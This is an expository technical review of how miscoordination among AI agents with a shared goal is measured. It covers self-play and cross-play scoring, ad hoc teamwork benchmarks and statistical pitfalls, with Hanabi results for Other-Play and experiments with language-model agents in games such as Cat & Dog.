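# Measuring miscoordination among AI agents with shared goals: zero-shot and ad hoc teamwork tests

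## Shared goals, conventions and unfamiliar partners

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal, whether people, robots or software, choose actions that don't fit together. Two drivers heading towards each other can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Game theorists have studied such problems for decades. These problems now matter in practice for artificial intelligence because agents from different developers have begun to interact. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars from rival firms on one road and coding software in which models from several providers write parts of the same program.

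*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the agents' goals. The definition of miscoordination used here follows that report: agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. If their goals differ, the failure is called conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as between sellers in a market.

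Agents share a goal in the strict sense only if they want the same outcome. Two rowers in one boat do, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not, because only one can win it. Several agents working for one owner on one task can share a goal exactly. Cars from rival firms share one approximately, because each would lose far more in a collision than it could gain by pushing ahead.

Game theory models the strict case as a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward and so have no reason to lie, threaten or bargain. The remaining difficulty is that the game may have several equally good equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. On a road, for example, everyone could keep left or everyone could keep right. Each of these equilibria is a convention, a way of acting together that works only if all players follow the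 same one. A convention mismatch occurs when two agents follow workable but different conventions.

Becoming more skilled with a familiar partner need not help an agent coordinate with an unfamiliar one. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or poker, all optimal strategies are interchangeable against an optimal opponent, so a program can perfect its play in private and then use it against anyone. In common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, two optimal strategies can fail when paired. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots that learn in pairs settle on one side at random, never crash with their training partner, and crash half the time with a robot from another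 training run. Further practice does not reduce these crashes, because each robot already has a perfect record in training.

Other abilities could help: talking to the partner, predicting its actions, or noticing that no convention exists and slowing down. Slowing down is a safe fallback, an action with a lower but certain reward that needs no shared convention. So far, Hayler and colleagues find that more capable language models do not reliably coordinate better, though more capable systems may still turn out to have more of these abilities.

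### The lever game

The standard small example comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two strangers each pull one of ten levers once, without talking. They receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, so the expected reward is 1/10.

Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. One lever gives a reward of 0.9, and the other nine give 1. An agent that maximises reward with a familiar partner will settle on one of the nine, and chance in training determines which. When it meets a second agent with the same sort of history, the probability that both have settled on the same lever is one in nine, so the expected reward is about 0.11. Two agents that both pull the 0.9 lever receive 0.9 every time, about eight times as much.

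| Expected reward | Partner has settled on an arbitrary 1-lever | Partner pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has settled on an arbitrary 1-lever | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only with a partner who also pulls it. With an agent that always pulls the same 1-lever, it earns zero, as the table shows. Suppose a stranger pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and is otherwise equally likely to pull any of the nine others. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*q* on average and any particular 1-lever earns (1 − *q*)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once *q* exceeds roughly 0.11. That threshold is low, but whether a given population of strangers meets it depends on how their designers built them.

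The argument also depends on what the players can see. If both could read numbers on the levers, two people might well choose lever 1. Such an option is called a focal point because players expect each other to choose it for reasons other than its payoff. The usual example is the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend lost in New York City. Hu and colleagues rule out focal points by assuming that agents share no labels, so one agent's third lever may be the other's seventh, and only the payoffs can distinguish a lever. This assumption is hard to apply to language models, which need some label to name a choice. In a repeated game of five equal levers, Hayler and colleagues address this by showing each player the numbers in a private scrambled order.

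### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means testing an agent with the partner it was trained with, or with a copy of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners that were trained, generated or developed separately. In the lever game, agents that choose an arbitrary lever worth 1 score 1 in self-play but about 0.11 in cross-play, while agents that choose the one lever worth 0.9 score 0.9 in both. Selecting agents by self-play score would therefore favor the ones that usually fail with unfamiliar partners.

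Hu and colleagues observed this when they trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. They repeated the training from 30 different random starting points. The self-play agents scored the full 1 point with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs. A second group was trained with their Other-Play method, which rewards an agent for doing well with partners that break ties differently. These agents converged on the 0.9 lever and kept their score with unfamiliar partners.

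The meanings of self-play and cross-play depend on the kind of agent. For Hu and colleagues, one training run produces strategies for both players. Self-play scores those two strategies together, and cross-play pairs strategies from different runs. A language model has no training run for the particular game, so Hayler and colleagues treat one response to a prompt as the counterpart of a run. If the model writes a program that plays both roles (a code agent), self-play is the score of that one program. If developers instead prompt the model for each move (a text agent), self-play pairs two instances of the same model, with the same prompt but different roles. These instances have never practised together, so even self-play can fail, which would make little sense under the older definition. Cross-play can be narrow, pairing two programs from the same model, or wider, pairing agents from two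 different models.

### The decision process behind the tests

Most of this research describes its tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. The task of the two robots that must avoid each other is an example.

The process has a set of agents, here two. The world has a state, such as the positions and speeds of both robots, and each agent has a set of actions, such as swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier affects this probability.) Each agent receives an observation, perhaps a camera image, rather than the state itself, and the probability of each observation depends on the state. One reward function gives all agents the same reward for each combination of state and actions, which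 makes the task a common-payoff game. The last two parts are a probability distribution over starting states and a horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent cannot see the state, so its policy maps its own history of observations and actions to either an action or a probability for each action. The setting is called "decentralised" because no central controller sees all the histories. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and its value is the expected sum of rewards over the episode. The lever game is about the smallest case, with two agents, one state, nothing to observe, ten actions and a single step.

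This format allows an exact account of what makes a convention arbitrary. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry of the process as a relabelling φ of its states, actions and observations that leaves everything else as it was. Writing *s* for the current state, *s′* for the next and *a* for the agents' joint action, the transition rule must satisfy

P(φ(*s′*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = P(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

and the reward and observation rules must satisfy the matching conditions. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-levers is a symmetry of the lever game, and there are 362,880 of those. None of them moves the 0.9 lever. A policy of pulling one particular 1-lever turns into a different policy under most relabellings, and nothing in the description of the game favours the original over the variant. Agents that train together can break such ties in step with each other. Agents that train apart have no means of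 doing so.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research programmes address the problem of the unfamiliar partner, and they put the designer in different positions.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination between separately built agents the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues imagine several AI designers whose agents will meet in situations that nobody can list in advance. The designers may talk beforehand only about method, and the problem is "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Each designer then applies the rule alone. The agents play once with the policies they bring, and have no record of each other's behaviour to learn from. But each agent can assume that its partner had the same kind of preparation. In the lever game, the designers can agree on a general principle, such as avoiding choices that a relabelling would change, and this principle leads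 their agents to the 0.9 lever even if the designers never discussed levers.

How much the designers may agree on is disputed. Treutlein and colleagues show that when designers share a learning rule but no labels, several incompatible policies can tie for best under Other-Play. Suppose a game has three levers, two worth 1 and one worth 0.5. If both players guess between the two better levers, they score 0.5 on average, and if both choose the odd lever, they score 0.5 for certain. Other-Play does not choose between these policies, and two agents that resolve the tie differently get nothing. Treutlein and colleagues add a shared tie-breaking function and prove that the repaired method is optimal for the problem as stated. They then argue that the problem statement is itself flawed, because a shared tie-break is an arbitrary convention of the kind it was meant to exclude. They propose letting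 designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. This is closer to the intent, but they offer it as an informal starting point, and it leaves the line between high-level ideas and implementation details to judgement.

In ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls only one agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken (2005). Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) named it and set out the formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. That paper opens with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. The strangers who run to help share a goal, but none knows who has a phone or first-aid training, or even which languages the others speak. A good helper quickly works out what the others can do and takes the missing role. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork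 Research*, define the problem as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also assumes that the designer has no control over the teammates and that the teammates behave collaboratively.

The teammates may be old software that nobody can change. Stone and colleagues write that if such a teammate follows a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it. Sometimes the best response includes teaching the teammate. In one of their examples, two agents take turns at three slot machines whose payoffs only the first agent knows. The second agent cannot use the best machine and always plays whichever of the other two has paid more so far. The first agent may do well to play one of those poorer machines for a turn so that its partner can see the result.

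Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination recommend different actions in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues suppose an ad hoc agent prepared for a population of self-play agents. Those partners all pull 1-levers, so the agent's best policy is to pick one of the nine 1-levers at random, which scores 0.11 on average. An agent built for zero-shot coordination pulls the 0.9 lever instead. Both choices are correct for the partners each agent expects, and either agent would do worse with the other's partners.

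The difference grows if the game is repeated, say for ten rounds, and each player sees what the other pulled. If an old program always pulls the same 1-lever, an ad hoc agent can copy it from the second round on and earn about 9.1 points in total, while an agent committed to the 0.9 lever earns zero. But two copying agents playing together swap levers every round and score nothing, unless they happen to match in the first round. Stone and colleagues warn that even the simplest cases become intricate when the teammate also adapts. Treutlein and colleagues describe one remedy, which they credit to a 1999 algorithm by Craig Boutilier: both agents choose at random among the best actions until they match. With nine levers, this takes nine rounds on average, whereas two agents committed to the 0.9 lever match in the first round.

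## How cross-play and ad hoc teamwork are scored

Cross-play tests score pairs of agents, and the two agents in a pair often have different jobs. In Cat & Dog, a small game that Hayler and colleagues use, one player, Alice, sees whether there is a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice loses points. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1. A right guess by Bob earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns half a point. If the players agree on what the light means, they score 10. If they don't, their safe fallback is for Alice to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees them a score of 5.

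An agent may play Alice well and Bob badly, so each pair plays both ways round. Write π_i¹ for what agent *i* does in role 1, π_j² for what agent *j* does in role 2, and J for the average total reward the two earn together. The cross-play score of the pair is

J(i, j) = ½ [J(π_i¹, π_j²) + J(π_j¹, π_i²)].

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extends this to *n* players by averaging over every way of assigning *n* agents to the *n* roles.

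### The cross-play matrix

Testing every pair in a group of S agents fills an S × S table, the cross-play matrix. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the score with agent *i* in role 1 and agent *j* in role 2, so each pair of different agents fills two cells. The diagonal holds the self-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, take the mean of the diagonal as the average self-play score and the mean of everything else as the average cross-play score:

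SP = (1/S) Σ_i J(i, i)

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} J(i, j)

The SP–XP gap is the self-play (SP) score minus the cross-play (XP) score. In a game that scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, where each player has one fixed choice, XP is the share of pairs that match. Studies of focal points call this share the coordination index.

Here is an invented matrix for three agents in a game worth at most 10 points.

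| | A in role 2 | B in role 2 | C in role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in role 1** | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| **B in role 1** | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| **C in role 1** | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A and B score (1 + 3)/2 = 2 as a pair. A and C score 5, and so do B and C. The diagonal averages 25/3, or about 8.3, and the other six cells average 24/6 = 4, so the gap is about 4.3. Only A and B clearly lose points when paired, because C does no worse with either of them than it does with itself. Someone who saw only the gap might instead think the three agents follow three incompatible conventions.

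### What the diagonal measures

Subtracting the cross-play score from the self-play score makes sense if the self-play score measures how well the agents can do when they share a convention. It usually does for trained policies and code agents, because a single training run or program determines how both roles are played.

A text agent's answers as Alice may not fit its answers as Bob. Hayler and colleagues prompted language models 100 times from the same position in Cat & Dog to see how they would play each role. As Alice, Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, whichever animal was there. As Bob, it guessed cat if the light was on and dog if it was off. If two copies of this model played together, Bob would therefore guess cat almost every time, be right about half the time, and the pair's average score would be roughly zero.

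The same model can have very different self-play scores in the two formats. Programs by Grok 4.1 Fast scored a perfect 10 in Cat & Dog self-play, but the same model averaged −0.75 over 100 games when prompted for each move. With a self-play score that low, the gap between self-play and cross-play can't measure reliance on private conventions, because the agents already fail to coordinate in self-play. For text agents, the self-play scores on the diagonal are better read as results for one more pairing of unfamiliar agents that happen to run on the same model.

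Code agents can also score higher in cross-play than in self-play. In ten rounds of the game with five equal levers and scrambled numbers, programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.27 points with themselves and 9.18 with other programs by the same model, an SP–XP gap of about −6.9. One possible explanation is that two copies of one rule keep swapping levers, like the copying agents described earlier, while two different programs can end up choosing the same lever.

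### What the two agents do not share

Cross-play can only detect failures that come from a difference between the agents, so the choice of what to vary limits what a test can find.

Most tests of zero-shot coordination use agents trained with the same algorithm, code and settings, and vary only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. If the agents fail together, chance alone was enough to give them incompatible conventions. If they succeed, they may have avoided arbitrary conventions, or they may all have learned the same one because something in the shared code favours it. In the second case, they could still fail with an agent from another laboratory.

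To check whether implementation differences cause additional loss, Wolski and colleagues trained agents with the same algorithm, Other-Play, while changing details such as the number of network layers, the starting weights and the learning rate schedule. They found almost none. Ideally, separate teams would implement the algorithm from its description, but they consider this too expensive. One team made all the variants from a single reading of the description, so the test doesn't cover what happens when teams interpret it differently.

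With language models, testers can also pair two copies of one model with differently worded prompts, which can expose a convention that depends on the wording. Hayler and colleagues find that many code agents sort the options alphabetically to decide which signal means which animal. *Cat* comes before *dog*, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent applying this rule in English and another applying it in German would give the signals opposite meanings.

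Pairing different models adds every difference in how companies train them, including habits that all copies of one model share and that seed tests therefore miss. Pairing agents from different developers would also add differences in the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. That is closest to deployment, but a low score is hard to explain because any of these differences might be responsible. Hayler and colleagues wrote the prompts for all their agents, so their pairs of rival companies' models test coordination across models but not across developers.

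### Weak partners

A low cross-play score can mean that one agent is bad at the game. In the invented matrix, agent C scores 5 with everyone, including itself. A simple correction is to compare each pair's score with the lower of its two agents' self-play scores. The shortfall is then 0 for A and C, 0 for B and C, and 8 for A and B, the only pair with conflicting conventions.

The lower self-play score is a sensible baseline if the team can do no better than its weaker member, as when two robots carry a table. In other tasks, a strong player can make up for a weak one, and the mean of the two self-play scores may be fairer. A and C together score 2.5 below that mean. There's no general rule for choosing a baseline, so a study should state which one it uses and check whether its conclusion holds under the other.

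Self-play also doesn't show why C scores only 5. C may play badly, or it may be a text agent whose two roles don't fit together. A solo test, in which one agent sees everything and controls both roles, can separate these explanations. If C scores 10 in the solo test, it has the skill to play well but fails to coordinate. Davidson and colleagues use solo runs this way in their maze tasks. In Cat & Dog the solo task is trivial, since a player who sees a cat only has to say "cat". Such small games have the advantage that almost any lost points are due to poor coordination.

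Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies in 22 implementations and, to exclude weak agents, discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5. This keeps incompetence from lowering the cross-play average, but the result then applies only to competent agents, and a system in use may have to work with weaker ones. Filtering by each implementation's average can also miss weak policies. One implementation that passed had three noticeably weak policies among its eight, and those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs.

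### Failures that the mean hides

An average score can hide failures to coordinate, so Hayler and colleagues also report a coordination failure rate, the share of games in which the joint reward is at or below a threshold. Suppose one pair scores 8 in every game, and another scores 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest. Both pairs average 8, but only the first record would be acceptable for two cars at a junction. With the threshold at 0, the first pair's failure rate is 0% and the second's is 20%.

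In one experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent in a card game that offers a safe 8 or a risky 10. It averaged 7.80 in self-play and failed in 21% of games. With a coordination-friendly definition (a short statement of general coordination principles) added to the prompt, the average hardly changed, at 7.78, but the failure rate fell to 3%.

Failure rates from different games are not comparable because the thresholds for failure differ a lot in strictness. In a ten-round game where the safe choice guarantees 50 points, Hayler and colleagues set the threshold at 49.5, so any pair that does worse than playing safe has failed. In the ten-round lever game they set it at 0, so a pair fails only if it never matches. GPT-5.2 has a failure rate of just 2% there, although it averages 7.24 matches out of 10.

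A threshold also treats every failure below it as equally bad. In another of their games, Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Each turn loses 1 point, a collapse loses 1,000, and a game counts as a failure at −20 or lower. With the coordination-friendly definition, Grok 4.1 Fast improved its average from about −150 to −16, yet its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. The bridge did not collapse in any of the 50 games, since even one collapse would have pulled the average below −20. Instead, the players had begun waiting for each other to go first. Most people would prefer a delay to a collapse, so the mean is the better measure here, but separate rates for collapses and deadlocks would be more useful than either.

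### Small gaps between poor scores

An agent that pulls one of ten equal levers at random scores 0.1 on average, whether its partner is a copy of itself or a stranger. Its SP–XP gap is therefore zero, the same as for agents that coordinate perfectly. Forkel and colleagues report a less obvious case in the cooperative game Yokai, where they rewarded agents during training for keeping their choices random. When the reward was large enough, all training runs arrived at the same policy, which made the agents fully compatible, but they played extremely badly.

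The gap can even be negative when both scores are poor. In Brittle Bridge, the programs that Hayler and colleagues collected from five language models averaged about −185 in self-play and −147 with programs from other models. The best of them crossed the bridge with a score of −9, so most of the loss comes from programs that can't play the game even with themselves. Someone looking only at the gap would miss this and conclude that the programs have no trouble with unfamiliar partners.

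A better reference point is what a pair could have earned without any convention. Forkel and colleagues give an example with three actions. Two players receive 2 points if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and lose 2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either chooses action 3, they receive 1. Self-play training leads to action 1 or action 2, and in a large population half the pairs match, so XP is 0. Players who always choose action 3, the safe fallback, would score 1 with anyone. XP is poor in this game because it is below 1, and it would be just as poor if SP were lower. Readers can see this if a study reports SP, XP and the value of the safe fallback, but not if it reports only the gap between SP and XP.

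### Scoring one agent with many teammates

Ad hoc teamwork tests hold one agent fixed and vary its teammates. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes an early protocol based on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The tester keeps a pool of teams that the agent never met in training. Before each trial, the agent receives records of ten games that one team played among themselves. The agent then replaces a randomly chosen member of that team and plays a single game. The tester wipes the agent's memory after each trial and runs at least 1,000 trials per team.

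Instead of drawing a seat at random, a tester can work through all of them. For an *n*-player game, *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) defines the score of agent A with team T as

J(A, T) = (1/n) [J(A¹, T², …, Tⁿ) + … + J(T¹, …, Tⁿ⁻¹, Aⁿ)].

Each term replaces one team member and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent's overall score is the average over all teams in the pool.

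Protocols differ in how much the agent may learn. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, the agent gets ten sample games, which give it a chance to recognise the team's convention before play begins. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) follows a protocol that hides the teammates until training ends and then fixes the agent's policy, though the agent can still react to what a teammate does during a game.

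Raw scores again mix up two things, because a strong agent will score little with a hopeless team. *The Hanabi Challenge* suggests giving the team's own self-play score for comparison. Later studies mostly use a different baseline, the score of the best possible partner for that teammate, which researchers call its best response. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, uses the ratio

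J(agent, teammate) / J(best response, teammate).

Suppose an agent scores 12 with a teammate whose best possible partner would score 20, and 4.5 with a teammate whose best possible partner would score 5. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.9, so the agent came closer to the best achievable score in the second game, even though it scored lower there. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents with teammates they find difficult, uses a similar scale that starts at zero, because in all its tasks a bad enough teammate can keep the team's score at zero. The ratio makes less sense in games such as Cat & Dog, where scores can be negative. There one can instead subtract the agent's score from the best achievable score, as *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* does. It calls the difference *regret*.

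Finding the best response is hard. For a few simple scripted teammates, a programmer can write the ideal partner. For the others, *JaxAHT* trains a new agent with each teammate, tests each of these agents with every teammate, and keeps the highest score for each teammate. Even so, some agents in the benchmark beat this estimated maximum. *JaxAHT* suggests that an agent trained with many partners carries over useful skills, while one trained with a single difficult teammate may never learn to play well with it. The benchmark then raised the maximum wherever an agent scored higher. If the estimate is still too low, agents look better than they are. For example, if the true best is 20 and the estimate is 15, a score of 12 becomes 0.8 instead of 0.6.

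### How the pool settles the result

An agent's average score depends on which teammates are in the pool. If nine of the ten teammates keep left, an agent that always keeps left gets a nearly perfect score without any ability to adapt. Researchers therefore try to show that their pools contain several conventions. *JaxAHT* includes scripted teammates, teammates from several training methods and teammates modelled on records of human play. It pairs each teammate with the best responses to all the others. If those scores are clearly lower than the score with the teammate's own best response, no single way of playing suits all the teammates. The scores were mostly lower in this way, though teammates of the same type overlapped.

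Low scores in such a table might also arise because each best response fails after any small change in its partner. *JaxAHT* checks for this in the kitchen game Overcooked by training a classifier to recognise each pair from its moves alone. The pairs behaved in visibly different ways.

Pools also differ in the ability they test. *ConventionPlay* (2026) starts with teammates that each follow one fixed convention, so an agent can succeed by watching and joining in. It then adds teammates that adapt, but only within the set of conventions they were trained to handle. These teammates may be watching too, so the agent has to try a convention and see whether they can follow.

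Results from Cat & Dog show how much the choice of partner pool affects language models' scores. Hayler and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 write programs for the game. When paired with other programs by the same model, Gemini's programs scored a perfect 10 and Claude's scored −7.50. When paired with programs by other models, Gemini's scored −1.63 and Claude's scored 1.20. A developer who tested only with copies of the same model would pick Gemini, but in a mixed population Gemini loses its advantage, and both models score below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. Gemini's programs evidently share a signalling convention that helps only when the partner's program is also by Gemini.

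### Uncertainty when agents recur

Eight agents form 28 pairs, but the 28 scores are not independent, because one unusually weak agent lowers seven of them. Many studies have nevertheless computed the standard error as if the scores were independent.

A simple model shows the size of the mistake. Let the score of a pair be

X_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where μ is the overall mean, a_i says how good a partner agent *i* is in general, and e_ij says how well these two in particular fit together. If the a's have variance σ_a² and the e's have variance σ_e², and all of them are independent, the average over all pairs of S agents has variance

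4σ_a²/S + 2σ_e²/(S(S − 1)).

Treating the pairs as independent gives a variance of (4σ_a² + 2σ_e²)/(S(S − 1)) instead. This has the correct σ_e² term, for the fit between particular agents, but its σ_a² term, for general quality, is too small by a factor of S − 1. With eight agents that differ mainly in quality, the true standard error is about 2.6 times the one this formula gives.

Forkel and colleagues proposed a different estimate, which Wolski and colleagues adopted, in which each agent takes part in only one pair when agents from one implementation play each other. Eight agents then give four independent scores. This makes the standard error valid, but the estimate is less precise because it ignores most of the matrix. It also doesn't reduce the effect of weak agents, which on average appear in the same share of pairs as before, so a competence baseline is still necessary. An alternative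 that uses the whole matrix is to resample agents rather than pairs and recompute the average each time.

Testing more agents also makes it less likely that they all share a convention by chance. Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, as expected if pairs either share a convention or don't. In the three-action game described earlier, training leads to action 1 or action 2 with equal chance. With four training runs, all four end up on the same action one time in eight, and the test then shows no gap. With eight runs, this happens one time in 128.

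Hayler and colleagues also use separate pairs when they test programs from the same model, but six programs give only three pairs. Claude's −7.50 in Cat & Dog has a standard error of about 2. With three scores, a 95% interval extends more than four standard errors each way, so it includes zero. Their figures for pairs of different models use all the cells in a model's row and column. These cells share that model's programs, so the scores are not independent. The figures are −1.63 ± 2.05 for Gemini and 1.20 ± 0.55 for Claude, so it would be rash to conclude that Claude is the better partner for other models. Gemini's fall from 10 to below zero is large enough to be credible despite these problems.

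The same pair's score also varies by chance from game to game. Forkel and colleagues ignore this variation, which is reasonable when a simulator can easily play thousands of games. Text agents are slow and expensive, so Hayler and colleagues ran only five games for each seating in one of their Cat & Dog experiments. Grok 4.5 as Alice and DeepSeek V3.2 as Bob averaged 6.00, and they averaged −1.00 with the roles reversed. The second average has a standard error of 3.67, and a couple of lucky guesses would remove most of the apparent effect of role.

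More games would settle that question for Grok and DeepSeek, but they would not show how either model does with a partner outside the test. *JaxAHT* has the same limit because it computes its intervals by resampling results within each teammate, which keeps the pool of teammates fixed. Five commercial language models, unlike an algorithm's training runs, can't be treated as a random sample from a larger population, so the only way to learn about a sixth is to test it.

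## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can train dozens of agents on one game and pair them in every combination, so reinforcement learning produced the first large body of cross-play results. Most of these results come from the card game Hanabi.

### Hanabi and its hints

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they place, so a perfect game scores 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own.

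On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team gets a token back when a player discards a card or completes a stack with a 5. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the usual rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, however many cards it has placed.

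Hints are scarce. The deck holds 40 cards after the deal, and a player draws one after each play or discard. A team that places all 25 cards therefore has time for about 15 discards and can give about 28 hints: the first eight, 15 from discards and five from completed stacks. Telling a player both the colour and the rank of a card takes two hints, so players who wait for full information will often run short of hints, even though one hint can cover several cards.

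A convention lets players convey more information with each hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of partners who agree to name a colour only if the card is playable, so that "green" also means "play it". Agents that train together can also settle on meanings that have nothing to do with the colour. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a convention in which "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This works well for the two agents that trained together, but stops working well when one of them is paired with an agent from another training run.

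*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues; journal version 2020) established Hanabi as a benchmark, and one of its goals was for agents to play well with human partners. Agents soon became very good at playing with their training partners. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a training method from 2019, produced agents that averaged 23.97 points in self-play. But when Hu and colleagues paired 12 separately trained SAD agents with each other in their Other-Play study, the average fell to 2.52. In one of these pairs, an agent named a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner played its second card.

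### Other-Play

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable under the rules, so swapping them throughout doesn't change the game. There are 120 such relabellings. Ranks can't be swapped in this way because each stack has to run from 1 to 5. Other-Play includes the colour relabellings in training.

At the start of each training game, the program randomly relabels the card colours for each agent separately. One agent may then see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as yellow. Each agent chooses moves using its own colours, and the program translates those moves back into the real colours. Both agents receive the usual reward and learn from it as they would in self-play.

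Suppose the agents start to use "blue" for "play your leftmost card". The partner now sees a different colour most of the time, so the convention rarely works and the agents stop using it. A literal hint still works, because the partner learns which of its cards match, whatever the colour is called. Written as a formula, self-play training looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π¹, π²), while Other-Play looks for the highest average of

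J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all relabellings φ, where φ(π²) is the second agent's policy after its colours have changed.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Self-play here means play with the partner from training, and cross-play means play between agents trained by the same method but with different network designs or seeds.

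| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores a great deal and barely lowered self-play scores. Card prediction, an extra exercise in which agents learn to predict whether each of their own cards is playable, raised cross-play scores even more, although it doesn't involve swapping colours as Other-Play does. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

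Some conventions also survive the relabelling. One of the 12 agents trained with SAD and Other-Play took a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Since this rule treats all colours alike, swapping them doesn't change it. Without the worst agent, the average for that method rises from 15.32 to 18.28.

Yu and colleagues later found the opposite effect. When they added Other-Play to three training methods, cross-play scores fell for all three, including a drop from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. Each drop is only about one to two standard errors, so none is convincing alone, though all three are in the same direction. Even without Other-Play, their SAD agents scored far above the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues reported. One difference between the studies is that Yu and colleagues changed only the seed between agents, while Hu and colleagues also changed the network. A cross-play score in Hanabi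 depends on the whole training set-up, not just the named method.

### A test with twenty people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without any information about either. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

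People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite a hand-written program from 2017 that averaged about 15 with human partners.

These averages include points from games in which the team lost all three lives, which the usual rules score as zero. Even the Other-Play agent was an unreliable partner, since its teams lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. Under the usual rules, the Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play agent at most 3.75.

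The self-play agent could also coordinate with some partners it had not trained with. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, close to the 22.07 of the best Other-Play method. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of partners. Still, two agents with similar cross-play scores differed by more than six points when they played with people.

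### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the names of the colours. Off-Belief Learning, which several of the same researchers published a year later, starts with an agent that uses no conventions and then adds them in a controlled way.

To work out which cards it holds, the agent treats every past move as if a player had chosen it at random. A random player names green as readily when the green card is useless as when it is playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. For the rest of the game, however, the agent assumes that everyone will follow the same sensible policy that it is learning. The value of an action *a* is then

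Q(*a* | *h*) = Σ_τ P(τ | *h*, π₀) · E[*r* + V(τ′)],

where *h* is what the agent has seen, τ is a complete history including the hidden cards, π₀ is the random policy, *r* is the reward for the action and τ′ is the history after it. V is the expected future score if all players follow the new policy, π₁.

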